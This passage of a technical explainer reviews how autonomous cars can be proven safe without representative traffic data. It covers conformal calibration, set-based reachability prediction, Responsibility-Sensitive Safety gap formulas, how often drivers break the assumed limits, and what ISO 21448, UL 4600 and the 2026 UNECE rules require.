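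The method assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in other people's movements. Human decisions are often abrupt. If braking harder by 0.1 m/s² is enough to make a waiting driver cut in, the driver's path shifts by a lane width of about 3.5 metres, and β is at least 35 metres per m/s². The value of κ would then probably exceed 1. The method also needs a first plan that is known to be safe, and the theorem guarantees that the radius settles down only if κ is below 1/3. (In the drone simulation, it settled even though κ was 0.6.)

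The guarantee applies to each plan separately, with its own failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, as in the simulations, the union bound on the probability that at least one guarantee fails reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so confidence in all the plans together requires a smaller δ for each. The calibration also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare misses. For a target of 0.05% and δ = 0.05, it requires about six million runs of every plan, whereas the exact binomial calculation would require about 6,000.

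### What each method requires

The table below uses ε for the target miss rate.

| Method | What must be known | What it promises | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation limit | A limit τ on the distance to the new traffic | Miss rate at most τ higher | Useless if τ is much larger than ε |
| Density-ratio limit | A limit C on how much more common any case becomes | Miss rate at most C times as high | Excludes entirely new scenarios |
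| Ben-David and colleagues' bound | Change in scenarios, and λ | Limit on a classifier's error rate in the new traffic | Estimating λ takes new outcomes |
| New calibration (Han and colleagues) | Outcomes from the new traffic | Coverage for every movement, with confidence 1 − δ | About 16,300 cases per movement at ε = 0.05% |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Density ratio of every scenario; unchanged behaviour in each | Average coverage of 1 − ε in the new traffic | Less precise calibration, often larger sets |
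| Weights by age (Barber and colleagues) | That heavily weighted cases resemble today's traffic | Coverage of 1 − ε minus a limited loss | Fewer effective cases; loss can exceed a strict ε |
| Robust conformal prediction | A limit on the distance, in a chosen measure | Coverage of 1 − ε for every source within it | Larger sets; for some measures, trillions of cases |
| Generated calibration data (Rahaman and colleagues) | A measurable cause of the change; a limit on the model's error | Coverage and safe plans under the current conditions | Varied recordings, computing time, a safety margin |
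| Adaptive conformal inference | Each outcome before the next prediction | Miss rate close to ε on average over a long time | Corrects only after misses; periods with everything marked possible |
| Iterative plan updates (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | How strongly others react to the car; a safe first plan | Safety at the chosen rate for each new plan | Many runs of every plan; small steps between plans |

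## What can be guaranteed without a representative sample?

Without a representative sample of future traffic, engineers can still prove that a car will not cause a collision as long as everyone stays within assumed limits on what drivers can physically and legally do. The proof covers even scenarios that nobody has recorded, provided no driver breaks those limits.

### Every position a vehicle can reach

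Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, proposes that a car prepare for everything other road users can physically do within the traffic rules. If it also prepared for behaviour that breaks the rules, it could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle could always swerve into the car's lane. If it prepared only for likely behaviour, an unlikely manoeuvre could cause a crash.

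*Set-based prediction* computes the region that another road user can reach under such limits. Matthias Althoff, Markus Koschi, Christian Pek and others developed it at the Technical University of Munich. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) lists the limits and suggests default values, which are enough for a one-dimensional example.

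Suppose a vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway with a speed limit of 120 km/h. By default, it can speed up or brake by at most 8 m/s² and drives at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit, which is 40 m/s here. Above 7 m/s, its engine can accelerate it by at most 56/v at speed v. It does not reverse. After three seconds of the hardest braking, it has travelled

$$30\times3-\tfrac12\times8\times3^2=54\text{ metres}.$$

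With the acceleration limit alone, the vehicle could travel up to 126 metres. The speed limit reduces this to 114 metres and the engine limit to 98. The vehicle will therefore be between 54 and 98 metres ahead of its present position. At constant speed, it would be 90 metres ahead.

Each limit defines a region that contains the vehicle, so the overlap of these regions contains it too. If engineers forget a traffic rule, the predicted region is larger than necessary but still contains the vehicle.

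In two dimensions, the acceleration limit alone would let the vehicle move 36 metres sideways in three seconds. Koschi and Althoff's default rules keep it in the lanes for its direction of travel. Another rule forbids merging in front of the automated car without leaving a safe distance. Without this rule, the region of every vehicle in the next lane could spread across the automated car's path. The method also places imaginary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the edge of the area visible to the sensors, in case real ones are about to appear there.

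### Always keeping a way to stop

The planner has to keep the car outside the predicted regions until it reaches a safe state, such as a full stop. Suppose the car follows the vehicle in the example, also at 30 m/s, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. The vehicle ahead needs at least 56 metres to stop, so a gap of 34 metres is enough.

In every planning cycle, the car adds an emergency stop to its intended path and checks the whole plan against the regions. If the plan stays clear of them, the car carries it out. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, which also ends in a safe state. So if the car starts with a safe plan, it will always have one as long as the assumptions hold.

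Koschi and Althoff tried this with a BMW in a car park. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the car could not verify a new plan and stopped. They also ran the prediction during four drives of 17 km each in and near Munich. The planner found collision-free paths in all but a few situations, even in dense traffic. They computed those paths after the drives, because they did not yet have permission to let the planner steer, so they could not observe how other drivers would have reacted to the car.

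### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) applies similar reasoning to pairs of vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They considered it hopeless to prove safety by counting test miles, partly because every change to the planning software would require a new count. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision. They pointed out that no car can rule out all collisions, since on a busy motorway it may be surrounded by cars that could hit it.

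For two cars in one lane, let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car has a response time T, during which it may accelerate by up to a. After that it brakes by at least $b_r$, while the front car brakes by at most $b_f$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_rT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v_r+aT)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$ and does not reverse.

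With both cars at 30 m/s, T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 6 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s², the gap is 39 metres. This is five metres more than in the set-based example because the rear car may still be accelerating when the front car brakes.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too small. Two cars can therefore drive side by side in neighbouring lanes.

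The choice of $b_f$ determines how cautious the car is. The gap rises to 50 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and to 95 metres if it might stop instantly. With cars five metres long, a lane could carry about 2,450 cars an hour at the 39-metre gap but about 1,080 at 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise treats them as a balance between safety and usefulness that each society can strike differently.

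The required gap also depends on the weather. If the rear car can rely on braking at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, while the front car has better tyres and might still brake at 8 m/s², the gap becomes 119 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that few people would want a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. The alternative is to measure the road conditions, but then the proof also depends on those measurements.

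### Contracts between drivers

Cheng and colleagues, who argued that recorded driving cannot establish a sufficiently low miss rate, also suggest replacing statistics with rules. They propose *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which each driver promises to behave in a certain way on the assumption that others keep theirs. One such contract forbids misleading others about one's intentions. For example, a driver who slows down to let a merging vehicle in may not then speed up and hit it.

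This covers more than braking distances, because the car can also draw conclusions from what a driver has just signalled. Learned components would predict what drivers will probably do, and the contract would exclude the most dangerous alternatives. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this replaces one challenge with another, since someone has to find rules that drivers are certain to obey, and they did not test any such rules. A driver may slow down because of a phone call rather than to let anyone in, then speed up again without noticing the merging vehicle.

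### How often do drivers break the limits?

For all three approaches, the proof leaves a simple inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{the car causes a collision})\le\Pr(\text{an assumption is false}).$$

The right-hand side depends on real traffic, so it takes data to estimate it.

In early tests, Althoff, Koschi and colleagues compared their predictions with recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, and every recorded path stayed inside the predicted region. If the road users were independent, the clean-test formula gives 99% confidence that, in similar traffic, at most 0.43% of vehicles and 1.1% of pedestrians would leave the predicted region.

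On the drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff counted how often road users broke the assumed limits. The totals, such as 90,779 motor vehicles in 68 km, are so large that they must include the same road user many times, once for each planning step.

| Assumed limit | Share of observations that broke it | Average limit after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles accelerate or brake by at most 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 9.5 m/s² |
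| Vehicles drive at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 1.43 times |
| Vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% | – |
| Vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.27% | – |
| Pedestrians accelerate by at most 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.2 m/s² |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% | 3.4 m/s |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.07% | – |

A road user can break a limit and still stay inside the predicted region, so these are not miss rates. Most violations came from inaccurate measurements or gaps in the map. One vehicle apparently accelerated or braked at more than 14 m/s², which is hardly possible in normal driving. But a measurement error can also invalidate the proof, because the car then computes the region from the wrong position or speed.

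The table omits the rule against merging too closely in front of the car, although that rule keeps the car's lane free. Koschi shows scenes from a single afternoon's test drive in 2018, including a lorry suddenly changing into the car's lane at close range, a jaywalking pedestrian and a cyclist unexpectedly crossing the road. Such behaviour is rare in the recordings, so a learned predictor may rule it out, and the traffic rules also exclude some of it.

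Even a small violation can cause a serious collision. If the front car in the RSS example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at the permitted 39 metres can hit it at up to 42 km/h. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the RSS rules at all times, but considers the rules useful for deciding who was responsible after an accident.

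The physical limits should hold in any city, because tyres grip much the same everywhere. Traffic rules and how well people follow them vary, so the legal assumptions can fail in a new city. Without them, the car must prepare for everything physically possible and cannot pass an oncoming vehicle.

The method also assumes that the car classifies objects correctly. If its software mistakes a galloping horse on the carriageway for a pedestrian, it will apply the default pedestrian limit of 2 m/s, which is much too low. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) mentions a restriction called "no comet" in a proof about two vehicles in a single lane. The guarantee covers an unseen scenario only if the engineers have set correct limits for everything in it.

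### Dropping a limit or fitting it to data

In Koschi and Althoff's method, the automated car stops relying on an assumption about a road user once that person breaks it. If a driver is going at 1.5 times the speed limit, the car raises the maximum speed it assumes for that driver to 1.6 times the limit. If a cyclist leaves the permitted lanes, the car no longer assumes the cyclist will stay in them.

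This works for violations that last, such as speeding, but not for a sudden swerve that is over before the car can respond. The method can also leave the car without a safe plan. In one situation near Munich, the planner found no safe path. The map had no lane for a cyclist beside the car, so the program assumed only a limit on the cyclist's acceleration. Under that limit, the region a cyclist could reach after three seconds extends almost 16 metres in every direction from where they would be at constant speed. The region for an oncoming vehicle also crossed the car's lane, because the program had no information about right of way.

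Another reply is to fit the limits to recorded driving. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a learned predictor that estimates RSS limits, such as the hardest braking, from the past movements of surrounding vehicles. The aim is to make predictions more realistic and less cautious. But a driver who has only braked gently may brake hard next time. If the estimate for $b_f$ is 6.5 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in the example shrinks from 39 to 26 metres.

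Fitting the limits also brings back the sampling problem. Suppose engineers set $b_f$ to the hardest braking in 10,000 independent cases. They can then be 99% confident that at most 0.046% of new cases from the same source will exceed it, which is the same bound they would get from an error-free hold-out test of that size. Still, estimating a single number is easier than learning what drivers do in every scenario, and tyre grip limits how wrong the number can be.

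### A learned predictor with a fallback

A car can combine the two approaches. Koschi suggests using predictions of likely behaviour for comfort and set-based prediction for safety. The car uses the learned predictor to choose a smooth path and follows that path only if it passes the set-based check. If the predictor is poor, more paths fail the check and the car brakes more often, but the proof still holds. The guarantee depends on the check and the emergency stop, so the learned predictor does not need a bound on its miss rate.

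If the car instead normally relies on the learned predictor and switches to the cautious planner only after an alarm, the guarantee depends on the alarm, which may come too late or not at all. Checking every plan avoids this dependence, but the car must always keep larger gaps.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that the fallback responses it prescribes can reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption. Stopping can also be unsafe. *Passive safety* requires only that the car be at rest when a collision occurs, and Koschi considers it of limited use on roads because other road users may be unable to avoid a car that has stopped in front of them.

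A car that checks every plan still depends on learned components to detect other road users. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone, and no proof about braking can provide that guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want sensing errors to cause at most one death in a billion hours, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate this because they rely on independent sensing systems. With two such systems, each may fail in one hour out of about 32,000, a rate that about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure can establish with 95% confidence. As with Cheng and colleagues' laser scanner and cameras, most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming independence.

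### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a predictor misjudges a manoeuvre. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Manufacturers have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. They can set statistical targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain type of event, but they have to justify those targets themselves.

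UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. It sets no pass mark for test miles or error rates. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in use for signs that an assumption in the safety case is wrong. They discover many unknown hazards this way.

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Before the vote, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

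There are two sets of rules, a UN Regulation for type approval and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation. Besides the safety case, manufacturers need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. GlobalAutoRegs also lists amendments from two weeks before the vote, which would require manufacturers to document the limitations of their simulation tools and describe how the system falls back after a failure.

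More detailed guidance on the evidence was still in draft when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for submitting a revised version. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

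None of these documents accepts a statistical coverage bound as sufficient evidence. A manufacturer could include Chen and colleagues' bound of 0.048% in a safety case, but would also have to explain why 45 minutes of traffic in Los Angeles represents the roads where the car will drive, and what happens after a miss. A manufacturer that relied on set-based prediction would likewise have to justify its limits on braking, merging and detection.
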